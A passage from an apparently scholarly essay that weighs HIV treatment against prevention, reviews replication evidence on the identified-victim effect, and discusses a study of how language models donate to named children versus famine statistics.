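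This gives urgency some weight that Brock and Wikler's reply leaves out. A patient near death in 2002 could not wait for prices to fall, whereas many people infected that year lived long enough to benefit from the expansion that Over describes. But somebody who only counts lives can accept this point, because the expansion lowers the number of deaths that preventing each infection is likely to avert.

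### Taking drugs from patients

By 2012, trials had shown that antiretroviral drugs could also protect people who didn't have the virus, so prevention could now use up the very pills that patients needed. Macklin and Cowan (2012), in *Given Financial Constraints, It Would Be Unethical To Divert Antiretroviral Drugs*, consider three groups who might compete for them:

- people with advanced disease, who will die without the drugs;
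- people with HIV who are not yet sick enough to qualify for treatment, and who would become less infectious if they started early;
- uninfected people at high risk, who could take the drugs as pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP.

Macklin and Cowan would give AIDS drugs to people who are ill before giving them to healthy people to prevent new cases. They concede that other policies might prevent more deaths overall, but argue that the rule of rescue, urgent need and priority for the worse off together outweigh this. They call it "unethical to watch patients with treatable AIDS worsen and die" while healthy people get the drugs.

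The blog post criticizes them for restating principles that Brock and Wikler had already challenged, which is mostly fair. On urgency, for instance, they agree that the shortage of HIV drugs is permanent, but still say that urgent need "does seem relevant", citing the philosopher Frances Kamm's idea of counting the time until death. They also don't explain how much weight each principle has, so it is hard to tell how much weight three of them carry together. *Utilitarianism and the ethical foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis in resource allocation* discusses their list of principles and warns that advocates often pick whichever principle fits a policy they already favor.

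Macklin and Cowan's practical conclusion may need less support than they give it, however. Suppose there are enough pills either to keep 100 patients alive for forty years or to give PrEP for that time to 100 healthy people who each have a 2% risk of infection per year. Without PrEP, about 55 of the healthy people would become infected over the forty years. In one of the trials they cite, PrEP reduced infections by 62% to 73%. If it cut the yearly risk by two-thirds, about 23 would still become infected, so the pills would prevent roughly 32 infections. Each prevented infection would have to prevent about two more in other people before PrEP saved as many lives as treatment. At this level of risk, someone who counts only lives could also keep the pills for the patients.

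Cheap prevention methods such as condoms and male circumcision use up no pills, and Macklin and Cowan are willing to fund them from a prevention budget. They describe their conclusions as consistent with those of Brock and Wikler, who were writing about money. Their position leaves open what a ministry should do when spending on condoms means less money for drugs.

### Frick's defense of treatment

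In a chapter of the volume edited by Cohen and colleagues, Johann Frick defends giving treatment priority over prevention. He uses the same ex ante theory that he applies to miners and vaccines, under which the strongest individual claim takes precedence.

Suppose, using the old cost ratio, that a sum can either treat one patient who will otherwise die or pay for a program that lowers the risk of a fatal infection for 1,000 people from 5% to 2.2%. The program prevents 28 deaths on average. On Rüger's scale, the patient has a claim of 10, and each of the 1,000 people has a claim of 0.28. Frick's theory on its own therefore favors treating the patient.

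Few people will accept that without reservation, and Frick doesn't either. Twenty-eight expected deaths may already exceed the limit he accepts in the mine example. Stefánsson's square root makes the prevention program worth about 14 times as much as treating the patient. So if prevention saved 28 lives for each one treatment saved, neither philosopher's argument would give officials a firm reason to fund treatment. If the ratio were two or three to one, Frick's argument would still favor the patient, while Stefánsson's would depend on the shape of the curve and on how safe the healthy people already were.

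The two claims are also closer in strength where infection is common. A young woman in a badly affected district may have a 40% chance of catching the virus during her lifetime. If infection would kill her and a program could remove the risk, her claim would be 4. That is weaker than the patient's claim but no longer tiny, and it would outweigh the claim of a patient whom the drugs had only a 30% chance of saving.

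### Five reasons, with the names removed

These arguments give at least five reasons for treating patients first: they are ill now, they will almost certainly die without help, they will die soon, somebody may have promised to keep treating them, and they are identified people. In an ordinary clinic all five apply at once, so it is hard to tell which of them influences a judge's verdict.

Removing names only partly separates being identified from being ill, because a patient listed by file number, such as Patient 4417, is still identified. A better test draws on a problem that Macklin and Cowan mention in passing, which is that huge numbers of people in sub-Saharan Africa had HIV but had never been tested for it. A blood survey might show that 100 residents of a town have advanced disease without revealing which 100. These residents are as ill as the clinic's patients and will die as soon.

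| Reason to treat first | Official sees only file numbers | Nobody has yet found the patients |
|---|---|---|
| They are ill now | Holds | Holds |
| They will almost certainly die without treatment | Holds | Holds on Steuwer's view; on Frick's, each resident has only a small risk |
| They will die soon | Holds | Holds, if testing is quick enough |
| They have a promise of continued treatment | Holds | Doesn't hold |
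| They are identified people | Holds, though without names or faces | Doesn't hold |

Suppose a ministry can treat 100 patients on the clinic's list or, for the same total cost, find and treat the 100 in the town. Illness and urgency can't justify putting the list first. Macklin and Cowan's principles would mostly treat the two groups alike. When they introduce the rule of rescue, they quote a version about "identified people whose lives are imminently threatened", but the version in their conclusion covers everyone who will die without treatment and doesn't require them to have been identified.

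Promises are the most neglected of the five reasons. Center for Global Development's *The Global AIDS Transition* describes donors' obligation to keep paying for millions of patients who would otherwise have died, and Over calls treatment funded by donors "the first international entitlement". Nattrass, Hodes and Cluver (2016), in *Changing Donor Funding and the Challenges of Integrated HIV Treatment*, examine what happens in South Africa when donors move money from HIV programs into general health services. A patient who has taken the drugs for years has organized a life around them, so stopping that patient's supply seems worse than failing to start someone else's, even if both will die. But this reason gives no priority to a newly diagnosed patient over a healthy person, since neither has yet received anything.

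A doctor may owe a patient more than a government official does. The National Academies' *Strategies to Ensure Ethical Decision-Making Capacity for HIV/AIDS* distinguishes the physician's duty to act in the patient's best interest from the government's duty to distribute benefits and burdens justly. The right answer for a doctor could therefore be wrong for an official. A language model may change its verdict between two versions of a case because it answers one as advice to a doctor and the other as advice to an official.

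### The rule of rescue and NICE

The ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the phrase "rule of rescue" in 1986, after helping to assess new medical technologies. He saw the same impulse in the use of artificial hearts and transplants as in throwing ropes to the drowning or searching for travelers lost in the snow. He thought the impulse had "great moral significance" but could become a compulsion, "more instinctive than rational".

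In *The rule of rescue*, McKie and Richardson (2003) say the impulse to rescue includes a preference for identifiable over statistical lives, a reaction of shock and horror, and a preference for saving lives over other benefits. They also ask whether people act from duty or sympathy. Someone could favor lifesaving treatment without caring whether the patient is identifiable.

In the 1980s, Oregon tried to ration care by moving money from organ transplants to services such as prenatal care for poor women. Moore (1996), in *Caring for Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, recounts how the state refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant for a seven-year-old boy with leukemia, whose family had to appeal for money in public. His death became national news. Nobody could have published a similar story about a baby saved by the prenatal program. Most babies at risk of premature birth arrive at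 term even without prenatal care, so neither the mothers nor the officials could tell whom the program had helped.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the public health service should fund, and says it "cannot apply" the rule of rescue. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue in its approach* (Charlton, 2021) compares this statement with NICE's decisions on drugs for very rare diseases. NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. At that time, its usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. For very rare diseases, the limit was £100,000, rising to as much as £300,000 if the drug brought a large enough gain. NICE had approved all thirteen of the drugs it had considered for these diseases.

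The health service would otherwise spend this money on other patients. Charlton cites estimates that it can produce a QALY for £5,000 to £15,000, so spending £100,000 to £300,000 on one probably deprives other people of between 6 and 60 QALYs. Nobody knows who those people are, while the patients who benefit are much easier to identify. NICE expected one of the drugs to treat a single patient a year, and it invites patients and their families to describe their lives to the committee.

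Charlton concludes that NICE acts in line with the rule, though probably not because of it, and criticizes NICE for not explaining what else justifies the exception. NICE does mention small patient groups, their lack of alternatives and the manufacturers' need to recover the cost of research. It defines the rule narrowly, as a desire to help one identifiable person whatever the cost, which no public body with a budget could follow.

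These decisions don't prove favoritism toward identified people. Ten of the thirteen drugs were likely to give a patient at least five extra QALYs, while a typical new medicine gives about half of one. A contractualist could say that these patients have much stronger claims. Charlton considers a defense of this type, in which no number of small losses outweighs a large one, and points out that NICE can't rely on it without knowing what the displaced treatments would have done. Some of the people who miss out on those treatments may also be dying.

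People can also prefer cure to prevention when they are thinking only of themselves. In *Mortality Risk Insurance and the Value of Life*, Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif modelled how much individuals should value care for themselves at different stages of life. In their model, treatment is worth up to five times as much as prevention, even when both extend life equally, partly because people value extra life more when their health outlook is bleak. Hammitt and Treich similarly found that the amount people would pay depends on how much danger they are already in. A citizen who wants the health service to spend more on cures than on prevention may be thinking of what she would want for herself if she became ill.

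### When treatment is also prevention

HPTN 052, one of the trials that troubled Macklin and Cowan, also weakened the contrast they were writing about between treatment and prevention, because treating people with HIV helped protect their partners. The trial enrolled couples in which only one partner had HIV and randomly assigned the infected partners to start treatment early or later. Macklin and Cowan report that early treatment cut transmission to the other partner by 96%, while the Center for Global Development's *Are We Ready to Set Priorities for an AIDS-Free Generation?* (2011) gives 89%. The higher figure covers only infections that genetic tests traced to the partner in the trial, and the lower one covers all new infections.

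A pill given to a patient can therefore prevent both that patient's death and the deaths of people the patient would otherwise have infected. If treating Maria also kept two other people from catching the virus, an official who funded her treatment might only be trying to save more lives. The two policies had already appeared to work better together in the models. In the scenario that Lamptey and Wilson find most promising, treatment encourages testing and makes prevention more effective, and the combination avoids 55% of new infections and 27% of deaths. If treatment instead draws attention away from prevention, the figures drop to 17% and 16%.

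The trial didn't remove the choice between treating people who are ill and preventing new cases. People who start treatment early are often healthy, so treating them isn't a rescue, and Macklin and Cowan give them lower priority than people with advanced disease. The sickest patients may also not be the most infectious. *HIV Treatment as Prevention: Optimising the Impact of Expanded HIV Treatment Programmes* points out that health services had ranked patients mainly by CD4 count, as a sign of clinical need, and now also had to consider who was likely to infect others.

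Results from stable couples may not apply to a whole population either. In *HIV Treatment as Prevention*, Bärnighausen, Salomon and Sangrujee (2012) note that African patients typically started treatment with a CD4 count below 140, long after becoming infectious. Reaching them earlier would require testing almost everyone frequently, an expense that existing cost estimates left out. Adjusting for the higher cost of running small clinics raised one forty-year estimate for South Africa from $75 billion to $106 billion.

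Lenacapavir, which the United States approved for HIV prevention in June 2025, needs only one injection every six months. That largely answers one of Macklin and Cowan's doubts about PrEP, which was that people must take the pills constantly. Because lenacapavir is not part of standard first treatment, it competes with patients' care for money and staff but hardly for drugs. In PURPOSE 1, a trial among young women in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 who received it became infected, while the background rate was about 2.4 infections per 100 women per year. Even so, the drug doesn't change the size of each person's claim, since around 40 women must receive it for a year to prevent one infection.

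Zhang, Bärnighausen and Eyal (2019) argued in *Reply* that if donors cut their commitments, somebody would have to ration treatment, and that it was fairer to do so openly. In January 2025 the American government froze foreign aid, including the program that by 2024 had paid for more than 80% of PrEP worldwide. A waiver soon allowed HIV treatment to resume, but it restricted PrEP to pregnant and breastfeeding women. This ranking of treatment above prevention is close to Macklin and Cowan's. Officials in Washington did not know the patients by name, so sympathy with particular people is an unlikely explanation. The near-certain death of patients left untreated, or a duty to existing patients, would explain it better. Neither reason explains the exception for pregnant and breastfeeding women, since others who lost access ran comparable or higher risks of infection, though the exception does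 protect infants.

### Building a test item

HIV is a poor choice for testing whether identifying the victims changes a model's verdict, because treating one person also changes other people's risk of infection. A tester should choose a disease that doesn't spread from person to person and state that nobody has yet received or been promised the drug. The judge's role, the cost, and the number and timing of expected deaths must also stay the same. Otherwise, a model that switches from treatment to prevention may be reacting to one of these differences rather than to identification.

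Swapping treatment for prevention still changes too much at once, but the tester can split the swap into smaller steps. In each version below, the official can either pay for a drug or save Peter's leg. Without the drug, one death will occur, or is expected, in five years.

| Version | Who needs the drug | Change from an earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| A | Maria, who is ill | |
| B | One of 1,000 residents, who is ill; the sum pays for testing everyone and treating that person | From A: nobody knows who it is |
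| C | Maria, who feels well but carries a dormant infection that will kill her | From A: she isn't ill yet |
| D | One of 1,000 healthy residents, who carries the same dormant infection; the sum again covers testing | From C: nobody knows who it is |
| E | All of 1,000 healthy residents, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal infection in the future | From D: nobody's fate is settled yet |

If a model's verdict changes between A and C, that suggests present illness made the difference, because Maria is identified and certain to die in both. A change between A and B, or between C and D, shows that identification made a difference. It doesn't yet show that the model responded to Maria's name, since the official also loses information about who bears the risk, and for Frick that loss reduces each resident's claim to 0.01. To separate the effect of the name from the effect of that information,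 the tester can replace Maria with Patient 4417 in version A. If a model funds the drug in the first four versions and saves Peter's leg only in the fifth, the move from a settled fate to a shared risk changed its verdict.

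## What experiments on people show about identified and single victims

Identified victims differ from statistical ones in several ways at once, which makes it hard for psychologists to tell why people favor them and creates the same difficulty for someone writing a test item. Jessica McClure, the child in the Texas well, had a name and a face. She would certainly have died without help, the accident had already happened, and rescuing her would save everyone in the well. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, tried to find out which of these four differences matters. They knew of no earlier systematic study of the effect.

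Jenni and Loewenstein wrote pairs of scenarios with the same number of lives at stake and recruited 127 students and shoppers. Eighty-six rated the importance of each scenario separately, with the two scenarios in a pair placed apart. The other 41 saw both scenarios in a pair together and said which mattered more, if either did. They reasoned that a gut reaction would appear in the separate ratings and fade in the direct comparison, whereas a preference that people endorse on reflection would remain.

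| Possible cause | Version expected to matter more | Other version | Rated separately: expected, other, equal | Compared directly: expected, other, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | An injured young secretary who was driving to see her parents | An injured person | 8, 13, 64 | 4, 1, 35 |
| Certainty | Ten contaminated yogurts will kill exactly ten of 1,000 buyers | An allergy gives each of 1,000 buyers a 1% chance of dying | 26, 6, 54 | 11, 8, 19 |
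| Share of the group saved | A program saves all 25 people who die each year at one road interchange | A program saves 25 of the 50,000 people who die each year on American roads | 44, 13, 29 | 21, 3, 17 |
| Timing | A pesticide has already poisoned someone | A pesticide is about to poison someone | 12, 24, 50 | 7, 9, 25 |

The vividness pair, which comes close to changing only a name, had no reliable effect, even though the description of the secretary mentioned parents who would grieve for her. Certainty affected the ratings but not the direct comparison. When the choices differed in timing, people leaned slightly towards prevention. Only the share of the group saved made a clear difference in both the ratings and the direct comparison.

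A second study, of 121 travelers at Pittsburgh airport, had similar results. Some read a news story about an earthquake victim trapped under a parking garage, and said how strongly they would support making his rescue safer by closing a highway used by 230,000 cars a day. Adding his job, family and photograph didn't reliably raise their support, and those who saw the photograph said they cared slightly less about him. But travelers rated a plan to prevent two deaths at a road junction about 0.9 points higher on a ten-point scale when they read that four people had died there than when they read that 1,700 had died across Pennsylvania, though the difference just missed statistical significance.

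The airport study did find an identified victim effect when its two stories differed in several ways at once. Travelers imagined running a hospital and refusing to pay for something that might save a child. In one story, it was an experimental treatment with a 0.1% chance of saving a poisoned child. In the other, it was a screening program in a town with a 0.1% chance that any child would be fatally exposed. A child then died in both stories. Travelers felt more responsible for the child they had refused to treat, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. As with a treatment-prevention swap, the result can't show which difference mattered.

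Jenni and Loewenstein also ask whether each cause could justify the preference for identified victims. Favoring vivid victims would let press coverage decide who gets help. They place certainty in a "grey area", partly because the same choice can be described as saving lives or as losing them. They are also unsure what role the strong emotions that follow an accident should play in policy. They point out that the share of a group saved depends on how the group is defined, and one can define almost any group around a set of victims. A disease that kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population seems no worse than one that kills a tenth of a population in which everyone is susceptible. They allow exceptions, such as a disease that wipes out a whole family.

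The one cause that people endorsed on reflection is one that Jenni and Loewenstein think is hard to defend. It also differs from the concentrated risk that Daniels and Stefánsson care about. The figures 25 and 50,000 are numbers of deaths, not of people exposed to danger. Thousands of drivers use the interchange, and none of them is close to certain to die. People who prefer the interchange program like solving the whole of a small problem, and that preference neither supports nor undermines the claim that someone facing certain death should come first.

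### Victims already selected

Even a first name tells people something about a victim, and they may respond to that information rather than to the fact that the victim is a particular person. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by identifying victims only by number. Students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 in tokens, and half then lost theirs in a draw. Each student who had kept the tokens could share them with one who had lost them. Some drew the other student's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards.

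The 39 students who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, and the 37 who had not gave $2.12. About the same share of each group gave nothing, but 46% of the first group gave at least half their money, compared with 19% of the second. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). But Small and Loewenstein assigned students to the two versions in blocks of ten, so they had fewer independent observations than the number of students suggests.

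They then ran an experiment with a real charity, Habitat for Humanity, which builds homes for poor families. They paid 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh $5 for an unrelated survey and handed them a letter from the charity. The letter described four families and said that the charity either had already chosen the neediest or would do so later. When the charity had already chosen, 69.5% of people gave something and donations averaged $2.93, compared with 56.9% and $2.33 when it had not. A separate group of 42 students who read the letters rated the charity's trustworthiness, the family's need and their own sympathy about the same in both versions, so the study did not establish why selection mattered.

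Under most of the theories considered so far, including Frick's, these differences are mistakes. Steuwer could defend the students, who gave more once a random draw had settled the recipient. That defense doesn't work in the Habitat for Humanity case. The charity chose according to need, so facts about the four families had largely settled the choice in advance.

A much larger study, *Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2023), didn't find the effect. It included two experiments with 3,671 participants and was a registered report, meaning that a journal accepted the plan before anyone knew the results. Participants could take more money for themselves or do more for a real child living in poverty. In the first experiment, a selection swap, the researchers matched each participant with a child either before or after the choice. In the second, a name-only swap,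 participants either learned nothing about the child or saw a photograph with the child's name, age, gender and nationality. When participants knew what their choice would do for the child, neither being matched beforehand nor seeing these details made them more generous.

Vu and colleagues wanted to know whether people help identified children out of concern or to avoid guilt, so in some versions participants had to click a button to learn what their choice would do for the child, and could choose selfishly without finding out. Participants helped unselected or unidentified children less often in these versions, which suggests that some people help only when they can't avoid knowing. Identifying the child made no significant difference to this drop.

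Their method is limited because a choice between two options records whether people help but not how much they give. In Small and Loewenstein's laboratory study, the difference was nearly all in the amount. But in the Habitat study, selection also raised the proportion of people who gave anything, and an experiment as large as theirs should have detected a similar increase.

### One child or eight

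*The “identified victim” effect* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) introduced the idea of a singularity effect. Students in Jerusalem read that one sick child, or a group of eight, would die without an expensive drug, and said how much they would contribute. Some of them also saw the children's names, ages and pictures. This identifying information raised contributions for the single child but not for the group.

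In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with American adults recruited online. They enrolled 2,003 people and kept 1,835 after exclusions. Of these, 930 saw versions that matched the original four, and the rest saw versions that also gave the children's nationality.

| Children in the appeal | Kogut and Ritov: average offer, local currency | Majumder and colleagues: average offer, from $0 to $5 |
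|---|---|---|
| One, identified | 52.96 | 2.75 |
| One, unidentified | 36.06 | 2.85 |
| Eight, identified | 29.95 | 2.72 |
| Eight, unidentified | 45.37 | 2.70 |

The original pattern is striking, but it came from only 112 students, about 28 in each group, and their offers varied widely. Among those who read about one unidentified child, the standard deviation was 70, almost twice the average offer. The published interaction test gave F = 7.12 (p = 0.009), but the averages and standard deviations in the table's source imply an F of only about 2.7, which is not significant. Kogut and Ritov presumably analyzed the amounts on a different scale, as researchers often do when a few people offer very large sums.

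The new study did not find the pattern. For a single child, identification lowered offers by 0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.13). This rules out an effect close to the 0.62 reported for the original, but not a small one.

Both sets of results are also odd because this is a group swap, and none of the theories discussed so far gives a reason to offer less for eight children than for one. The American respondents offered neither more nor less for the eight, although they read that $500,000 would save the one child or all eight. If this is an error, it concerns the number of victims rather than whether they are identified.

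Nationality did make a difference. For one identified child, the average offer was $2.94 if the child was American and $2.58 if the child was Russian. For eight children, it was $2.80 and $2.22. A name can reveal which group a victim belongs to, so a tester who replaces a familiar name with a foreign one may be measuring loyalty to a group. Comparing a name with a file number still has some of this problem, because the name may reveal a nationality that the number doesn't.

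### Rokia, the famine and lessons about bias

In the best-known experiments on teaching people about the effect, Small and colleagues paid people on a university campus in Pennsylvania $5 for a survey, then gave them a letter from the charity Save the Children. One letter had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. The other gave figures, such as three million Zambians facing hunger. In the first study, with 121 people, those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average and those who read the figures gave $1.17. In a later study, with 159 people, the averages were $2.38 and $1.14.

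This comparison is closer to a name-only swap than to any of the others, but the letters differed in more than the name. The letter about Rokia said that any donation would go to her and change her life for the better. The letter about the famine described a disaster affecting millions and gave no indication of what $5 could do. People could have given more to Rokia because their money seemed more likely to achieve something.

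Half the participants in the first study also read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example. After the lesson, donations to Rokia fell to $1.36, while donations to the famine victims stayed about the same, at $1.26.

Participants might have taken the lesson as a hint that donors give too much to children like Rokia. Small and colleagues therefore told 99 other people either that donors react more strongly to specific victims or that they react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference. Donations to Rokia also fell without a lesson about the bias. Adding the famine figures to her letter cut donations from $2.38 to $1.43, and people who had just done arithmetic gave her less than people who had just described their feelings. Neither task affected donations to the famine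 victims.

The proposed explanation is that a particular child arouses quick, automatic sympathy, which deliberate thought can weaken, while statistics arouse little sympathy and thinking about them doesn't add any. The evidence for this is incomplete, because people who read about Rokia didn't report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the figures. But feelings predicted donations best among people who read about Rokia without having had the lesson, with a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other three groups.

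Small and colleagues write that the bias is "simply that people care inconsistently", since nobody can say what the correct donation is. They don't conclude that people give too much to identified victims or too little to statistical ones. They suggest that the inconsistency may be useful, because without it people might give less overall. Deliberation needn't always reduce giving. They cite an experiment in which people judged whether patients with AIDS deserved help with the cost of drugs. Liberals who could concentrate helped patients they blamed for their illness as much as other patients, but distracted liberals helped them less.

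Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) replicated Small and colleagues' comparison with different materials and found no identified victim effect. Identification explained 0.0% of the variation (95% confidence interval up to 0.3%). If the basic difference is unreliable, so is the finding that a lesson removes it, because the lesson worked by lowering the high donations to Rokia.

### Combining the studies

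In 2016, Lee and Feeley published a meta-analysis that combined 41 estimates of the identified victim effect from many studies. They found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Identification would then account for a quarter of one percent of the variation in help, equivalent to raising donations by about a tenth of a standard deviation. In the Habitat study, that would have been about 23 cents, compared with the 60 cents that Small and Loewenstein observed.

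Even this average may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. Majumder and colleagues point out that the three largest studies in the collection found almost no effect, and one with 12,802 participants had a correlation of 0.004. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalyzed the collection with a method that corrects for missing negative results and estimated a correlation of 0.002. They calculated that the data were about fifteen times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

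Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that this method pulls estimates towards zero twice, once through its assumptions about how large a real effect would be and again by averaging in a model with no effect. A result close to zero may therefore hide a real effect, particularly one that is larger in some situations than in others. This is a reason to be cautious about the figure of 0.002, but the objection doesn't apply to the very large studies, whose results were close to zero before correction.

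The use of imaginary donations can't explain why Majumder and colleagues failed to replicate the effect, because the experiment they repeated had used imaginary donations too. Vu and colleagues used real money and real children, and they also found no effect. Defenders of the effect could otherwise argue that the failed replications were unfair tests, since Small and Loewenstein had warned that people may feel less when no real money is at stake.

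A related complaint is that the materials were too weak. Majumder and colleagues slightly distorted the children's pictures to hide their identities, and they capped offers at $5, whereas the original study had set no limit. Many respondents offered the full $5, and such a cap can hide a difference among generous people. But the second experiment by Vu and colleagues showed participants a photograph of a single poor child, the kind of appeal for which Lee and Feeley had found the effect most reliable. If the effect appears only with certain pictures, it is not a general fact about how people treat identified victims.

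The latest review also casts doubt on the identified victim effect. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam put the effect among the findings that failed to hold up in field experiments and a registered report. Among the papers on giving that they could check automatically, 13% contained an error that changed whether a result was significant, and 70% of those errors favored the paper's own hypothesis. One related technique did hold up. Donors give more to a group if they first consider what they would give to help one person.

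### Separate and joint evaluation

Most of these experiments showed each person only one version of the appeal. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) examined what happens when people see both. In its ten studies, with 9,187 participants, some people rated one medical project from 0 to 100, some rated two side by side, and some had to choose between two. People who saw no difference between the projects could use a random number generator to choose. These imaginary decisions about which patients to treat are closer to moral verdicts than donations are.

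| First project or second project | Average ratings when each appeared alone | Chose the first when forced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 identified or 3 unidentified children with cancer | 87 and 80 | 73% |
| 3 identified or 3 unidentified adults with COVID-19 | 70 and 60 | 65% |
| 1 identified or 3 unidentified children with cancer | 80 and 80 | 13% |
| 1 identified or 3 unidentified adults with COVID-19 | 56 and 60 | 13% |
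| 6 patients now or 6 in a year | 73 and 70 | 99% |
| 4 patients now or 6 in a year | 69 and 70 | 80% |
| 6 of 6 patients in need or 6 of 100 | 79 and 44 | 84% |
| 4 of 4 patients in need or 6 of 100 | 73 and 44 | 46% |

Identification had a modest effect when the numbers were equal. It raised the ratings of projects seen alone, though participants didn't set aside significantly more money for them. When people had to pick, about two-thirds chose the identified patients. The preference vanished when it meant saving fewer lives, with only 13% choosing one identified patient over three unidentified ones. People seem to treat identification as a tie-breaker, the role Daniels gave to concentrated risk.

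The number of patients showed the opposite pattern. Among people who each read about only one project, those whose project treated one identified patient rated it about as highly as those whose project treated three unidentified patients, since neither group had another number to compare with. Erlandsson explains this by distinguishing how easily people can evaluate a feature from whether they think it should influence the decision. People find it hard to say whether three patients is a lot, but once they see two numbers they agree that more is better. They respond more easily to a face, but few people think it justifies letting others die.

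Kogut and Ritov had found something similar with appeals for a single child and for a group. According to Small and colleagues, people gave more to the single child when they saw only one appeal, but gave similar amounts to each when they saw both. Seeing both also reduced giving overall. When people had to choose one appeal, more chose the group than the single child.

Timing, by contrast, mattered mainly when people compared projects directly. When rated separately, a project to treat patients now and a project to treat patients in a year received almost the same ratings. When the options were side by side, 80% chose to treat four patients now rather than six later. People stood by this preference on reflection, although it meant treating fewer patients. Timing is also one of the things that change when treatment is swapped for prevention. Brock and Wikler would call the preference for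 treating patients now a mistake, but someone who doubts that a project planned for next year will go ahead could defend it.

When people rated projects one at a time, the share of the group saved had by far the largest effect on their ratings. A project that treated six of six patients scored about 35 points more than one that treated six of a hundred. Because of this effect, people even rated a project that treated four patients well above one that treated six. When they saw both projects together and had to choose, slightly more than half preferred to treat six. Jenni and Loewenstein's main result has therefore held up better than the identifiable victim effect, which they set out to explain.

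In an invariance test, whether a judge sees the two versions separately or together matters as much as what is swapped between them. A judge who sees them in separate sessions is like a person who rates one project alone. If the same judge sees them together, a difference in the verdicts may disappear, as with Kogut and Ritov's single child, or appear for the first time, as with the delay of a year, even though the wording of both cases stays the same.

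### From the size of the effect to its justification

It is not well established that people reliably give more to an identified person than to an unidentified one in equal need. A reasonable estimate of the average effect is between zero and about a tenth of a standard deviation. The evidence for the singularity effect is weaker still, since the closest repetition of the original experiment found nothing. Other studies listed by Majumder and colleagues found the opposite, with more compassion for eight children than for one, or more help for three adults than for one. Two fairly small studies with real money found Small and Loewenstein's selection effect, but a much larger study did not. Erlandsson's forced choices are the best evidence that identification matters to people at all, but they also show that most people drop their preference for the identified victim once it would mean saving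 fewer lives.

These experiments concern names, pictures and selection. None asked people to choose between one person's certain death and the same expected number of deaths spread across many people, with nothing else changed. Jenni and Loewenstein's yogurt scenarios came closest, with ten certain deaths in one and a 1% risk for each of 1,000 buyers in the other, but neither scenario identified the buyers who would die. The experiments therefore provide the least evidence about the risk-spread swap, on which philosophers disagree most. Frick and Stefánsson could accept every failed replication, because neither thinks a name or a photograph gives anyone a stronger claim.

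Even a large and reliable effect would not have shown that people were wrong, because experiments measure how strongly people respond to a difference, not whether they have a good reason to. The share of the group saved has one of the largest effects in this research, yet Jenni and Loewenstein think policy should usually ignore it. A preference for saving people who would otherwise certainly die could be just as large and still be fair.

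The donation studies also don't show that anyone contradicted themselves. The $2.83 for Rokia and the $1.17 for the famine victims came from different people, each of whom made one decision about money they were free to keep. Calling the gap an error assumes that the two appeals deserved the same response.

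## What language models do when the victim is named

Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, tested 16 language models with the psychologists' donation appeals in ten experiments and analyzed 51,955 answers. In most of them, the prompt told the model it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could give any whole number of dollars to Save the Children, though no real money was involved. It then presented either a named child or figures about famine in Africa. The child was often Rokia, the girl from Mali in the letter used by Small and colleagues, but four other children were also used, and the figures came in five wordings.

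In the first experiment, the models gave $4.06 on average to a named child and $3.79 to the famine victims. Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.223. Raiyan describes this as about twice the effect in people, based on Lee and Feeley's average of about 0.10.

The models differed widely. Raiyan also ran each prompt at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At zero, a model nearly always picks the most likely word.

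| Model | Named child | Famine victims | d overall | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | Undefined (no variation) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
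| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

Both ends of this range are uncertain. The figure for Kimi K2.5 comes from only 35 answers. GPT-5.2 favored the named child at one temperature and the famine victims at the other, and GPT-OSS-120B did the reverse.

There is also less evidence about each model than the number of trials suggests. Nearly all the averages at each temperature are exact multiples of 20 cents, as they would be if each of the five texts got the same whole-dollar answer every time. At temperature zero, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $2.80 for the named children and $3.00 for the famine victims. The simplest explanation is that it gave $2 to one child and $3 for each of the other nine texts, which would produce exactly the reported effect of −0.68. Raiyan attributes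 this result to training that favors "utilitarian fairness", but the difference may come only from the model giving one child a dollar less.

The pooled figure is also less certain than it appears. The results for individual models come from 1,823 trials, and the p-value reported for the pooled effect is consistent with that sample size. The averages for all 3,726 trials in the experiment imply a gap of about 17 cents, or a d of roughly 0.13, which is close to Lee and Feeley's figure for people. Three later experiments repeated the comparison as their control condition, with gaps of 36, 16 and 17 cents.

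### The five-dollar ceiling

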